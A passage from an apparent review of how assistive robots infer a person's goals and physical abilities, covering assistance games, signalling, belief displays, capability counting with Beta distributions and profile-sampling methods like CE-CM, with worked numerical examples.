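Information-gain maximisation measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ). Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit. If the probabilities shift to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. Researchers developed the method for automated driving, where a car can probe another driver with small movements. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that such probing beat passive learning in simulated traffic. In the kitchen, a probe can waste a step. Ghose and colleagues' version also rewarded actions that suited the most likely goal, but the robot still made overly specific moves early on, such as fetching an onion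 when the goal turned out to be a smoothie.

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian Delegation, in which each agent infers which part of a job the others are working on, then decides whether to join in or do something else. In the original tests, it coordinated well even with unfamiliar partners, and its inferences resembled those of human observers. Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it from simultaneous action to strict turns, and had it look ahead two moves instead of four. Some of its 11.0 extra steps may therefore reflect a poor fit with the task.

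The team also tested each half of the cost function separately. The robot predicted the goal well with generality alone and poorly with the belief term alone, though it took fewer unnecessary steps with the belief term. This is surprising, since the belief term was supposed to be the informative one, and it suggests that much of the steering comes from the robot using up the shared steps. The full method did better than either half on every measure.

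These simulated cooks made no mistakes, never changed their goal and could not skip a turn, and their behaviour came from the same recipe models that the robot had learned from. In 2025, Ghose and colleagues had found that information-gain maximisation and the version of critical decision points that did not use history often failed to detect when simulated people changed their minds.

The evidence from a physical robot consists of two demonstrations with a researcher as its partner. In the first, the goal was a kale and tomato smoothie. The robot fetched yogurt and water, the researcher added the distinctive ingredients, and the robot made one unnecessary move. The three alternative methods led to seven to ten extra steps. In the second, the goal was a parfait with nuts and chocolate. The robot confused this with a version that also contained fruit, and it took three extra steps, compared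 with eight to ten for the alternatives. A researcher who knows how the robot works may respond to it differently from someone at home.

### People who act to be understood

The simulated cooks followed their recipes without trying to help the robot learn, but a person who knows that the robot is trying to infer her goal may act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a goal θ that only the person knows. They share a starting belief about which goals are likely, see the same situation and observe each other's actions. Because the robot earns reward only by serving the person's goal, both players benefit when it learns θ, so the person has a reason to teach it.

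Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as well as she can for herself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game about office supplies to prove that this isn't always the best way for her to act. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is from 0 to 1. She first makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

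If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, the robot infers a strong preference and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's turn.

Two staples lead to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and one of each leads to 51. Making one of each is therefore best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

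The best pair of strategies is hard to compute in larger games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the problem reduces to a POMDP whose hidden state combines the situation with the goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In their solutions, the person teaches through her actions and the robot interprets them as teaching. This planning is still too slow for a robot to do while it is helping someone.

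### Settling the goal in one move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) identified a class of assistance games in which the robot can learn the goal from a single action, with little computation. In its example of a four-block structure, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will add one each. A low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

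A robot that takes her actions at face value can get stuck. If she wants the low shape, she must put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, either place is fine, so the robot expects the side half the time. When it sees a block at the side, its belief b in the low shape rises to

2b / (1 + b)

If b was 20%, it rises only to 33%. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top. Putting her block on top instead would also have led to the tall shape. Whenever b starts below one third, she has no move that gets her the low shape, however rational the robot assumes she is.

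The person and the robot can solve this by each considering how the other reasons. A person who wants the tall shape does slightly better by putting her block on top. That rules out the low shape, whereas a block at the side leaves some chance that the robot will make the wrong move. A robot that expects her to reason this way can infer from a block at the side that she wants the low shape. Its belief in that goal then rises to 100%, whatever it was before.

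Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in this class of games, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies, and the person and robot do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof requires every goal to have its own signal, meaning that the person's best actions for one goal are never best for another. Signalling must also leave her no worse off. The result holds in the limit of perfect rationality, where she always takes the better action, even if it is only slightly better. In the block example, when b is below one third, the better action's advantage shrinks exponentially as she expects the robot to act more decisively on its belief.

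Many tasks fall outside this class. In the office supplies game, the signal cost 0.02. In the shopping task, the person has only five choices on each turn, so a single move can't distinguish all eight lists, and the robot would need to see several.

The robot also takes a risk if it expects signals from someone who isn't sending any. The table shows how often it would build the wrong shape if 20% of people wanted the low one and the robot believed this at the start.

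| | Person ignores what the robot will infer | Person chooses the clearer move |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes moves at face value | 20% | 20% |
| Robot expects signals | 40% | 0% |

The 40% comes from people who want the tall shape and happen to put their block at the side. The robot mistakes this for a signal that they want the low shape, and builds it.

Milli and Dragan (2019) proved a general version of this asymmetry in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. In any game with shared rewards, a robot that wrongly expects a person to teach does no better than a literal robot working with a person who is teaching. The proof assumes that the robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects, and that the person's attempts to teach do not make things worse.

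They also used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. One group only tried to score points, while the other knew that a learner would watch and use what they showed. With the first group, a literal robot, which took the moves at face value, was better at inferring which colours were safe than a robot that assumed people were teaching. It was also slightly better with the second group, but that difference was not statistically significant. People in the second group taught in different ways, and the standard model of teaching described only 70% of them better than the literal model did.

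Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals gives people more control over what it does, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block example, that control helps people who know how to use it but leaves those who don't worse off. Lazarski and Fisac rely on proofs and calculations, with no human participants, so their evidence does not show how many people would choose the clearer move.

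### Showing the person the robot's guess

A person can correct the robot more easily if she knows which goal it has currently inferred. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* with 25 people who steered a robot arm by joystick, using the group's earlier camera-based assistance. Participants shelved groceries and sorted recycling from a cluttered table.

The researchers compared four ways of presenting the guess. Two used a screen, which showed either a box around the most likely target or boxes around all the candidates, with labels and confidence scores. The other two used a voice, which either named the target whenever the guess changed or read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%. Participants also used the assistance without feedback, and the joystick alone.

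All four displays increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the person's assigned goal and reduced how often the guess changed. The inference program was the same in every assisted condition, so the improvement must have come from the participants. Once they could see or hear a wrong guess, they steered in ways that corrected it sooner.

Showing the full belief did not consistently add to this benefit. The four displays did not differ significantly in how well the guess matched the goal. Trust rose significantly only when people sorting recycling saw a single box, with an average rating of 5.52 out of 7 compared with 4.56 without feedback. No display significantly increased trust in the shelving task.

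Preferences depended on the task. For shelving, 52% of participants liked the full visual display best and 24% chose the single box. For the more cluttered sorting task, 48% chose the single box and 16% the full display. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Few people chose the voice that read out several candidates, and one found it too distracting. The researchers recruited participants on a university campus and have not yet tested the displays with people who have motor impairments, for whom each correction may take more effort.

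### Burden and manipulation

A person can ignore a display, but steering works without her noticing, so some may object that the robot is manipulating her. Steering may also burden her, since the robot takes the easy shared steps and leaves her the distinctive ones. In the simulations, every step took the same time no matter who did it, so they could not reveal this burden.

The concern about manipulation is reasonable, because the method also works on people who want to hide their goals. Ghose and colleagues used it in a game of hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots, one driven by a researcher. The seeker let itself be seen so that the hider would flee toward a critical decision point, then withdrew and watched which way the hider went. It caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, compared with 51 when it tried to get closer and 66 when it explored at random.

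In the kitchen, the robot shares the person's goal, and its steering moves are also meant to help her. It prompts her to make a choice earlier than she otherwise would, but leaves the choice to her. This differs from other work on influence, which Ghose and colleagues describe as steering people toward safer or more precise goals and assuming that they are unsure and open to persuasion. The distinction holds as long as the robot's list of possible goals is complete. If her goal is missing, the robot may waste her time on steps that suit only other recipes.

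The robot could also be open about its uncertainty and ask. Questions interrupt, so Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, weigh the robot's uncertainty against the cost of interrupting. The robot asks when

H > C × log n

where H is the entropy of its belief, n is the number of plausible goals and C is the cost of interrupting. The highest entropy that n goals can have is log n, so C sets the fraction of that maximum at which a question becomes worthwhile. C is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. With four goals at 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 68% of the maximum. The robot would stay quiet while C was 0.9 and ask once it fell below 0.68. It chooses the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled when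 the options are oatmeal and parfait.

In 967 simulated sessions, the robot heard a vague preference such as "sweet" at the start and had no list of recipes. Using a small language model, it identified the goal correctly 57.5% of the time without asking questions and 75.2% of the time when it asked them. Asking about two questions over an average of 22.7 steps also reduced mistakes from 4.90 to 4.10 per recipe.

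When the robot had the full list of 30 recipes, steering by critical decision points led to 2.12 mistakes, compared with 1.64 for a robot that heard preferences and asked questions. Asking therefore helped only modestly in this case, and it requires a person who can answer.

Three members of the research group who had not worked on the project also tried the system with a real robot. While one of them was making a salad, the robot asked whether the dish would go in the pan or the bowl. After the answer, it helped with the salad, though it also poured unwanted oil into the bowl. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to make each decision. The researchers have not yet studied how people feel about being asked questions. The steering demonstrations could not show how people feel about being steered, because the only partner was a researcher.

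## Estimating what the person can do

The methods described so far assume the robot already knows what the person can do. In the shopping task, the robot starts by assuming the person can pick up everything, and has to correct that assumption while the two of them fill the basket.

### Separating ability from physics

An ordinary decision model hides ability inside its transition probabilities. It gives the probability that the basket gains a yellow cup when the person reaches for one, but mixes together her chance of getting a good cup and whatever happens to the cup afterwards. Lee and colleagues separate the two by adding the outcome of the action as a middle step:

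P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, o) × P(o | a)

Here s is the contents of the basket before the action, s′ is the contents afterwards, and a is the action she attempts. The sum covers the two possible outcomes o, success and failure. P(s′ | s, o) describes the physics of the task, and P(o | a) is the agent's capability.

Suppose one cup in ten rolls out of the basket even after a successful pick. The person succeeds with yellow cups 50% of the time, so each attempt adds one to the basket with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The robot succeeds 80% of the time, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Only the capability differs, so the program can switch to a new partner without relearning the physics. It can also keep its estimate of a partner's capability when the setting changes, as long as the actions stay the same.

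The formula assumes that the chance of success depends only on the action. If the person can reach cups at the front of the table but not at the back, the designer has to define these as two actions or let capability vary with the situation, which makes the model more complex.

It can also be unclear whether the person or the environment caused a failure. The shopper's 50% success rate with yellow cups comes from faulty cups, not her grip. In a shop with no faulty cups she would succeed every time, so a robot that still used the 50% figure would underestimate her.

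### Counting successes and failures

The robot does not know the person's success rate, so it keeps a probability distribution over all the values the rate could have. With two possible outcomes, a convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters that work like counts of successes (S) and failures (F). The expected success rate is

S / (S + F)

After each attempt, the program adds 1 to the matching count, which is the exact Bayesian update for this distribution. The Dirichlet distribution extends the method to three or more outcomes. If the counts for a good cup, a faulty cup and a dropped cup are 5, 4 and 1, the estimates are 50%, 40% and 10%.

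The starting counts need not come from real attempts. The designer can choose them to reflect the success rate they expect and how confident they are in it. With 4 successes and 1 failure, the estimate is 0.80. If the person then fails three times, the counts become 4 and 4, and the estimate falls to 0.50. A robot that starts with 40 successes and 10 failures has the same initial estimate, but the same three failures lower it only to 40/53, or about 0.75. The larger counts represent a more confident belief, with an initial standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with 0.16 for the smaller counts.

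The choice matters most when the starting assumption is badly wrong, as it is for the cleaning agent. A robot that starts from 9 successes and 1 failure would need to see nine failures in a row before its estimate fell below 50%. The shopper has only six turns per round, so this would take a round and a half. If the robot started from 0.9 and 0.1, which also gives an estimate of 90%, a single failure would lower the estimate to 45%. But with such small counts, one unlucky failure by a capable person would lower it just as much.

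### What the robot has to see

Counting works only if the robot can observe which action the person attempted and whether it succeeded, or something that reveals both. If she reaches toward a bottle and stops halfway, the robot may not be able to tell whether she failed to lift it or changed her mind. A robot with an ordinary camera could not tell the faulty yellow cups from the good ones, so it would count every faulty cup as a success.

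People also tend not to attempt what they know they cannot do. If the shopper knows that she cannot pick up the cleaning agent, she won't try, and the robot never sees the failures it needs to count. Lee and colleagues therefore added an action that let a participant use her turn to signal that she wanted an item but could not pick it up. The model treats this signal as a failure. In their simulations, the robot quickly learned what its partner could do.

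Without such a signal, the robot may mistake unwillingness for inability. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses Beta distributions to estimate willingness, measured as how likely a person is to go along with the robot's interventions. In the game it studies, a person steers a robot across a frozen lake, and the robot can block or overrule moves it considers unsafe. In two studies, with 30 and 28 people, team performance depended on how the robot intervened, and adapting to each person improved both performance and trust. The same arithmetic is used to estimate ability, so the designer has to make sure that the events being counted reflect only the one being estimated.

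### Carrying an estimate over to a new task

Counting treats every action separately, so a robot that has watched someone fail to lift a five-kilogram box learns nothing about whether that person can lift a six-kilogram box. To use what it learns from one action to judge another, the robot needs a description of ability that applies to more than one action.

Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, rate both people and tasks on scales from 0 to 1. For each scale, such as lifting, the robot believes that the person's ability lies somewhere between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u. If a task requires a level r, the estimated probability that she can meet the requirement is

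- 1 if r is no higher than ℓ
- (u − r) / (u − ℓ) if r is between ℓ and u
- 0 if r is at or above u.

With bounds of 0.2 and 0.8, her probability of success with a box that requires 0.5 is 0.5. If the task also requires reaching, and her probability of meeting that requirement is 0.8, the program multiplies the two and gets 0.4. After each attempt, it adjusts the bounds to fit the observed success rates. If she keeps failing with boxes that require 0.5, the upper bound falls, and so does the estimate for heavier boxes she has never tried. In simulations, allocating tasks this way earned a team more than allocating them at random or by an earlier rule based on known abilities.

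Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tried a version with people. A nursing robot collected medicines from shelves, and when it got stuck, it called on one of two people, one in the room and the other working remotely through a screen. Twenty people took part in pairs, solving Sudoku puzzles until the robot needed them. The program rated each person's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, starting with bounds of 0 and 1 and adjusting them over 20 minutes of practice.

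With the new method, the pairs fixed 85% of the robot's problems in time, compared with 69% when the program assigned problems at random. Participants solved puzzles just as quickly under both methods. The person in the room succeeded almost every time either way, so the gain came from giving the remote person more suitable problems, which raised that person's success rate from 40.5% to 55%. However, random assignment is easy to beat, and the new method also considered each person's past speed and current workload, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the ability estimates.

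Graded scales also require someone to rate every task. Genua and colleagues set the physical requirement at 0.1 to 0.3 for a failed grasp and at 0.9 to 1.0 for an object too large for the gripper. Their method covers only a fixed list of problems and does not model fatigue.

Occupational medicine may offer a more principled source of ratings. *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (Mandischer, Usai and colleagues, 2024) builds on IMBA, a German procedure for matching people with disabilities to jobs. IMBA rates abilities such as trunk movement, finger use and stamina on the same scale as the demands of the work, so the gap between them shows how much support the person needs. A robot could use such an assessment as its starting estimate instead of assuming that a new user can do everything.

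### Inferring abilities from how the work gets done

The counting and scale methods learn from attempts, so they learn little about whether a person can do a task she avoids. But avoiding a task can itself be evidence that she can't do it. If she always leaves the plates to the robot, even when she is standing next to them, she may be unable to pick them up.

Sun, Cohn and Leonetti (2023), in *Online Human Capability Estimation through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction*, estimated a person's abilities from the robot's own behaviour. A robot guide can drive fast only if the visitor can keep up, so they treated the visitor's ability to move fast as a precondition for driving fast. The robot learns by trial and error how to guide each visitor. The program compares the robot's learned actions with those of policies trained in simulation for visitors with different abilities, then uses Bayes'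 rule to infer which abilities this visitor has. Once it calculates that a visitor very probably cannot move fast, it rules out fast driving everywhere, including in places the two have not yet visited.

This requires a policy for every combination of abilities. Two yes-or-no abilities, such as moving fast and opening doors, need four policies, but twenty would need more than a million.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, avoid checking every combination by sampling. Their method, Capability Estimation via Contextual Models (CE-CM), describes a partner by a profile of yes-or-no abilities. After the robot and its partner finish a task, the program goes through these steps:

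1. It draws 500 possible profiles at random.
2. For each profile, a planner works out how the robot and a partner with those abilities would do the task together.
3. It compares each plan with what happened, and keeps the profile if the difference is below a threshold.
4. For each ability, it calculates the share of kept profiles that include it. If the share is above 50%, the robot assumes that the partner has the ability.

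The robot then uses the estimated profile to plan the next task. The plan covers both partners, but the robot carries out only its own part and uses the rest to predict what the partner will do.

Suppose the program keeps 60 profiles, and only nine of them (15%) include the ability to put things down in the bedroom. The robot would then plan to handle the bedroom itself. An ability that made no difference to the task would appear in the kept profiles about as often as in the original sample. In the household experiment described below, the program gave each ability an 80% chance of appearing in a profile, so the robot would keep assuming that its partner had such an ability.

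Unlike strict Bayesian updating, the method pools the profiles kept after each task, so a profile that fitted the first task stays in the pool even if the second task contradicts it. Yes-or-no profiles also cannot represent the shopper's 50% success rate with yellow cups, whereas counting can. But a profile applies to any task that draws on the same abilities.

### Tidying a simulated home

Tisnikar and colleagues first tested CE-CM in a simulated home with five rooms, where a robot and a simulated person had to clean four objects and put them in the right places. The profile had 20 abilities, four for each room: moving there, picking objects up, putting them down and washing them. Of the two people simulated, one could move anywhere but handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The other could do everything except put objects down in the bedroom and living room.

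After five tasks, the estimated profiles were almost entirely correct for both. A robot that assumed its partner had only the abilities it had seen the partner use learned more slowly, and one that assumed its partner could do everything never improved.

The simulated person could overrule the robot whenever its next action conflicted with the person's own plan. At first, the person overruled about 75% of the robot's actions. After five tasks, that share fell below 30% with the more able partner and below 5% with the less able one. Many of the remaining corrections were about the order of the steps, as the two plans often matched on who should do what. The less able partner was probably easier to predict because fewer plans were possible.

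### When ability does not settle what people do

In the simulated home, the researchers set in advance how burdensome each job was for each partner and gave the robot these values. They included, for example, the person's preference for handling the plates and bowls. This was an important advantage because, with preferences fixed, the best plan depended largely on a partner's abilities.

*Overcooked*, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes, leaves more room for choice. Tisnikar and colleagues used a version with 10 abilities and three kinds of simulated partner. CE-CM's estimates improved, and after five tasks they were wrong for 18 to 20% of the abilities. The robot also assigned its partners far fewer impossible actions. But the share of the robot's own actions that partners corrected hardly changed for two of the three kinds and fell only modestly for the third.

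Knowing what a partner can do rules out some plans, but several good ones may remain. Two cooks who can both chop and carry plates may divide the work either way. Their choice depends on preferences and habits, which CE-CM does not infer. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest estimating preferences together with abilities in future work.

The same freedom makes abilities harder to infer. For each profile, CE-CM compares a single plan with what happened. If the person fetches the plates first but the plan starts with the vegetables, the program may reject a correct profile.

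The researchers therefore developed CE-CM-Div, which generates up to 50 plans for each profile and keeps the profile if any plan is close enough to what happened. The plans must differ from one another by a minimum amount. In tests, a moderate minimum worked best, because a low one left out much of the variety in human behaviour and a high one discarded useful plans.

### How well it works with people

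To test both methods on human behaviour, Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 people playing 15 games of *Overcooked* each. The computer assistant showed its next move, and players could change it. Each person played five games under each of three restrictions on what they could do. The methods then had to infer the restriction from the recordings.

CE-CM usually found fewer than 10 matching profiles per task, which often left it unable to update its estimate. CE-CM-Div collected 120 to 175 after five tasks, and its estimates were much more accurate. The table shows the share of the 10 abilities that each method got wrong. The last column shows the error of a robot that assumes the player can do everything, calculated from the number of abilities each restriction removes.

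| What the player could not do | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div | Assume the player can do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle lettuce, onions or tomatoes | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20 or 0.40 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

A player who cannot handle any of the three vegetables lacks three of the 10 abilities, so assuming she can do everything gives an error of 0.30. For a player who cannot cut or deliver, the error depends on whether the restriction also removes the two abilities to use knives, which the game lists separately from chopping.

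Tisnikar and colleagues do not report this comparison for the human data. CE-CM-Div is a large improvement on CE-CM, but at best it is only 0.01 to 0.03 better than making no inference. If the second restriction removed only two abilities, CE-CM-Div is almost twice as bad as making no inference.

The need to allow for human variety may explain part of this. A fully able partner can follow any plan that a less able one can, by choosing not to do certain things. Avoiding a task is therefore evidence of inability only if an able person would probably have acted differently. Comparing behaviour with many plans, including inefficient ones, makes it easier to find one in which an able player happens to leave the tomatoes alone.

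The error score also counts all mistakes equally. If a robot assumes that a person can do everything, its only mistake will be to leave her work she cannot do. Another estimate with the same score might miss abilities she has, so the robot would take over work she could have done. Which mistake is worse depends on the task and the person. No robot acted on the estimates while people were playing, so the study cannot show how either mistake would affect a team. The players were also working around restrictions in a game, while people who live with a disability may have well-practised ways of working around it.

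### Using both partners' actions as evidence

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem of avoidance with pairs of simulated robots carrying an object together. One robot had a hidden limitation, such as a slow joint or a direction in which it could not move. If it never made a certain movement, it might have been unable to, or the task might not have required it. Its partner could also hide the limitation by compensating, for example by moving its own end of a beam to keep the beam on course.

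Their method uses the compensation as evidence. For each possible limitation, it predicts how both robots would move, assuming they are noisily rational, and calculates how likely their actual movements would be. An odd movement makes a correct hypothesis less likely without eliminating it, whereas CE-CM either keeps a profile or rejects it. Watching both robots roughly halved the error compared with watching only the limited one in one of the three settings, which used two fixed robot arms.

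After eight demonstrations, the new method's errors were 0.002, 0.019 and 0.009 in the three settings, compared with 0.302, 0.074 and 0.250 for CE-CM-Div. With the fixed arms, CE-CM-Div's error was the same after eight demonstrations as after one. A new helper then used the estimates to carry objects around obstacles with the limited robot. It succeeded in 92.6%, 85.2% and 63.0% of trials, close to the success rates of a helper that knew the true limitation.

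The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because CE-CM-Div was designed for choices such as who fetches the plates, not for joint movements. The simulated robots also chose their movements with the same model that the method used to interpret them. People will fit that model less well, and Ye and colleagues have not yet tested the method with them.

### A known goal and a well-informed partner

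CE-CM assumes that the robot and its partner both know the goal, and that the partner knows what the robot can do. Neither assumption holds in the shopping task. When the goal is hidden, an item the shopper passes over may simply not be on her list.

A mistaken belief about the robot can be just as misleading. The shopper might leave the sweets to the robot because she does not know that it cannot pick them up. Under CE-CM's assumption that she does know, the profile that best fits what happened would be one in which she cannot pick them up either, even though she succeeds every time.

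CE-CM also assumes that the partner can correct the robot whenever its actions conflict with her plan, so the finished task shows how she wanted the work divided. But the shopper must stay silent and cannot overrule the robot. If the robot spends a turn on a green cup that she meant to pick up herself, the program would treat this as part of her plan and as possible evidence that she cannot pick up green cups.

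## Separating what the person wants from what the person can do

A shopper stands in front of a bottle of cleaning agent and takes a cup instead. She may not want the cleaning agent, she may want it but be unable to lift it, or she may want it and be able to lift it but expect the robot to take it. The robot should leave the bottle alone in the first case and fetch it in the other two.

The same confusion can arise at home. Tisnikar and colleagues give the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. She may have chosen to share the work this way, or she may be unable to carry the object.

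### One cup, several explanations

In an invented version of the shopping task, list A includes cleaning agent, list B does not, and the robot considers the two equally likely. The shopper then takes a cup. If she wants the cleaning agent and can lift it, the probability that she takes a cup is only 0.2, because she would usually take the bottle. In every other case it is 0.8.

A robot that assumes she can lift the bottle lowers its belief in list A from 50% to 20%. But she can't lift it, so she would act the same way with either list, and a robot that knows this stays at 50%.

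Now suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she can lift the bottle. It has four combinations to consider, each with a starting probability of 25%.

| | Before | Likelihood of taking a cup | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A, can lift the bottle | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| List A, cannot lift it | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| List B, can lift the bottle | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| List B, cannot lift it | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

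The probability that she has list A is now about 38%, and the probability that she cannot lift the bottle is about 62%. The two beliefs are also now linked. If the robot later learned that she had list A, it should raise the probability that she can't lift the bottle to 80%. If it learned that she had list B, that probability should return to 50%. A robot that stored only the 38% and the 62% separately would lose this link, which is one reason to keep goal and ability in a single hidden state, as Lee and colleagues do.

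Seeing her take more cups does not solve the problem. A robot that assumes she can lift the bottle would give list A a probability of 6% after two cups and below 2% after three. If she can't lift it, the robot's confidence in ruling out list A has no basis. For a robot that is unsure whether she can lift the bottle, the probability of list A never falls below one third, and the probability that she can't lift it never rises above two thirds.

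The possibility that she is leaving the bottle to the robot weakens the evidence further. Suppose that half of the shoppers who want the bottle and can lift it would leave it for the robot. The likelihood in the first row of the table then rises from 0.2 to 0.5. After one cup, the probability of list A would be 45% and that of inability 55%, both close to where they started.

### Which mistake is safer

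A robot often has to act before it can separate what a person wants from what she can do, so it matters which wrong assumption does less harm. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) studies this for robots that learn goals from demonstrations. In the paper's main example, a person steers a robot arm by joystick to teach it to carry coffee. She wants the cup upright, but she cannot control the arm well enough to avoid spilling most of the coffee. A robot that assumes she could have made any movement concludes that she wanted to spill it, because she did not choose any of the many movements that would have spilled less.

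Jonnavittula and Losey mathematically compared overestimating a person's abilities with underestimating them, assuming she always makes the best movement she can. A robot that overestimates her abilities can become completely certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. For example, if the robot thinks she could make only one movement, it can't infer anything from seeing her make it.

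Waiting for her to reveal her limits would take the robot a long time, because she is trying to do the task well, not to show everything she can do. Suppose she can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and she is noisily rational with β = 5, meaning she usually picks the better action but sometimes errs. Even after 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen her flip it.

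Jonnavittula and Losey's robot compares each of a person's demonstrations with alternatives that it assumes would have been at least as easy for her. It generates these in three ways: adding small errors to the demonstration, using fewer joystick commands, or holding the commands steadier. For example, if the alternatives would spill more coffee than she did, the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

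Ten students taught a real robot arm three tasks using controls that prevented them from showing exactly what they wanted. The method estimated their goals more accurately than one that assumed they could give any demonstration, and the students rated it higher. Because their difficulties came from the controls, the study did not test how well the method handles the more varied limits of people with disabilities.

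When a robot infers a person's goal, underestimating her abilities is safer than overestimating them. But underestimating them can still lead to a poor division of work, so the robot needs evidence of what she can do.

### Failed attempts

A robot can learn both the goal and the limitation by watching a failed attempt. Suppose the shopper has not yet discovered that she can't lift the bottle, so she reaches for it 80% of the time when she has list A and 20% of the time when she has list B. When the robot sees her reach for it, the probability that she has list A rises from 50% to 80%. When she then fails to lift it, the robot learns that she can't, provided that someone who could lift it would never fail.

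In practice, able people sometimes drop things, so a single failure is weaker evidence that a person can't do something. The robot has to count successes and failures over time. Someone who knows her limits may also never try. If she did reach for the bottle, it might be for some other reason, so the attempt would be weaker evidence of what is on her list.

The robot also has to see the attempt and recognise that it failed. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, tested this in simulated homes and streets. A helper had to work out from its own camera images which objects its partner was collecting and what the partner could not do. The partners included a child who could reach no higher than 1.5 metres and a frail person with one sixth of normal strength. When these partners attempted something beyond their limits, their chance of success fell as the task became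 harder.

The strongest helper overall combined GPT-4 with a video model that recognised actions, including failed attempts to pick things up or put them down. The video model was 86% accurate on its validation clips. But across seven tasks, the partner wanted only 25 to 74% of the objects this helper delivered, compared with 82 to 91% for a helper that knew the goal.

The 25% came from the task in which the partner had no physical limitation, so confusing inability with preference cannot explain it. A helper that acted at random scored 24% on the same task. Du and colleagues attribute the poor inference to blocked or distant views and to a language model that did not balance watching its partner with acting on its own. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, but they would still need a clear view.

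### A gesture

The shopper's gesture for wanting an item she can't pick up is stronger evidence. Suppose that in the invented example she makes it half the time when she wants the bottle and can't lift it, and 1% of the time otherwise. One gesture then raises the probability of "list A, cannot lift it" from 25% to 94%, which is higher than any number of cups could have raised it.

The gesture uses one of her six turns, and it works only if she and the robot understand it the same way. If she points at the bottle because she would prefer that the robot take it, the robot will be right about her goal but will underestimate what she can do. Some of the people who most need help may be unable to gesture clearly.

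Each gesture also reveals an item on the shopper's list, a small exception to the rule that she cannot tell the robot what is on it. A robot in a home with no agreed signal would have a harder problem than the one in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

### Goals that change while abilities stay the same

Even if the robot sees no failures or gestures, it can learn over several rounds whether the shopper can lift the bottle. Suppose each round begins with an even chance of list A or list B, and the shopper takes a cup every time. If she can lift the bottle, the probability of taking a cup is 0.5, the average of 0.2 and 0.8 for the two lists. If she can't, it is 0.8 whichever list she has. Each round therefore multiplies the odds that she can't lift it by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

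The probability of inability rises to 62% after one round, 72% after two and 91% after five. When she takes a cup, the robot's belief in list A falls to 38% in the first round but only to 47% in the fifth. The robot still does not know which list she has, but it has mostly stopped treating her inability as a lack of interest.

Lee and colleagues' robot learns both what a person wants, represented as a list of items, and what the person can do. In a simulation with 10 lists and five kinds of item, it inferred the person's list more accurately than a planner that did not model ability.

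This method fails if the person's goals do not vary as the robot expects. Someone who can lift the bottle but never buys cleaning agent would also take a cup every time. After five rounds, the robot would be 91% sure that she could not lift the bottle. It would make the same mistake with someone who always left the bottles to the robot. It could also draw the wrong conclusion if a person's abilities changed between rounds, for example as she recovered from an injury.

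### Learning to estimate both

In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate a simulated person's goals and abilities together from her recent actions at home. The network estimated six abilities, including how high she could reach, how much she could lift and whether she could open things. The simulated person attempted tasks she could not do, such as opening a microwave, so the robot could learn from her failures.

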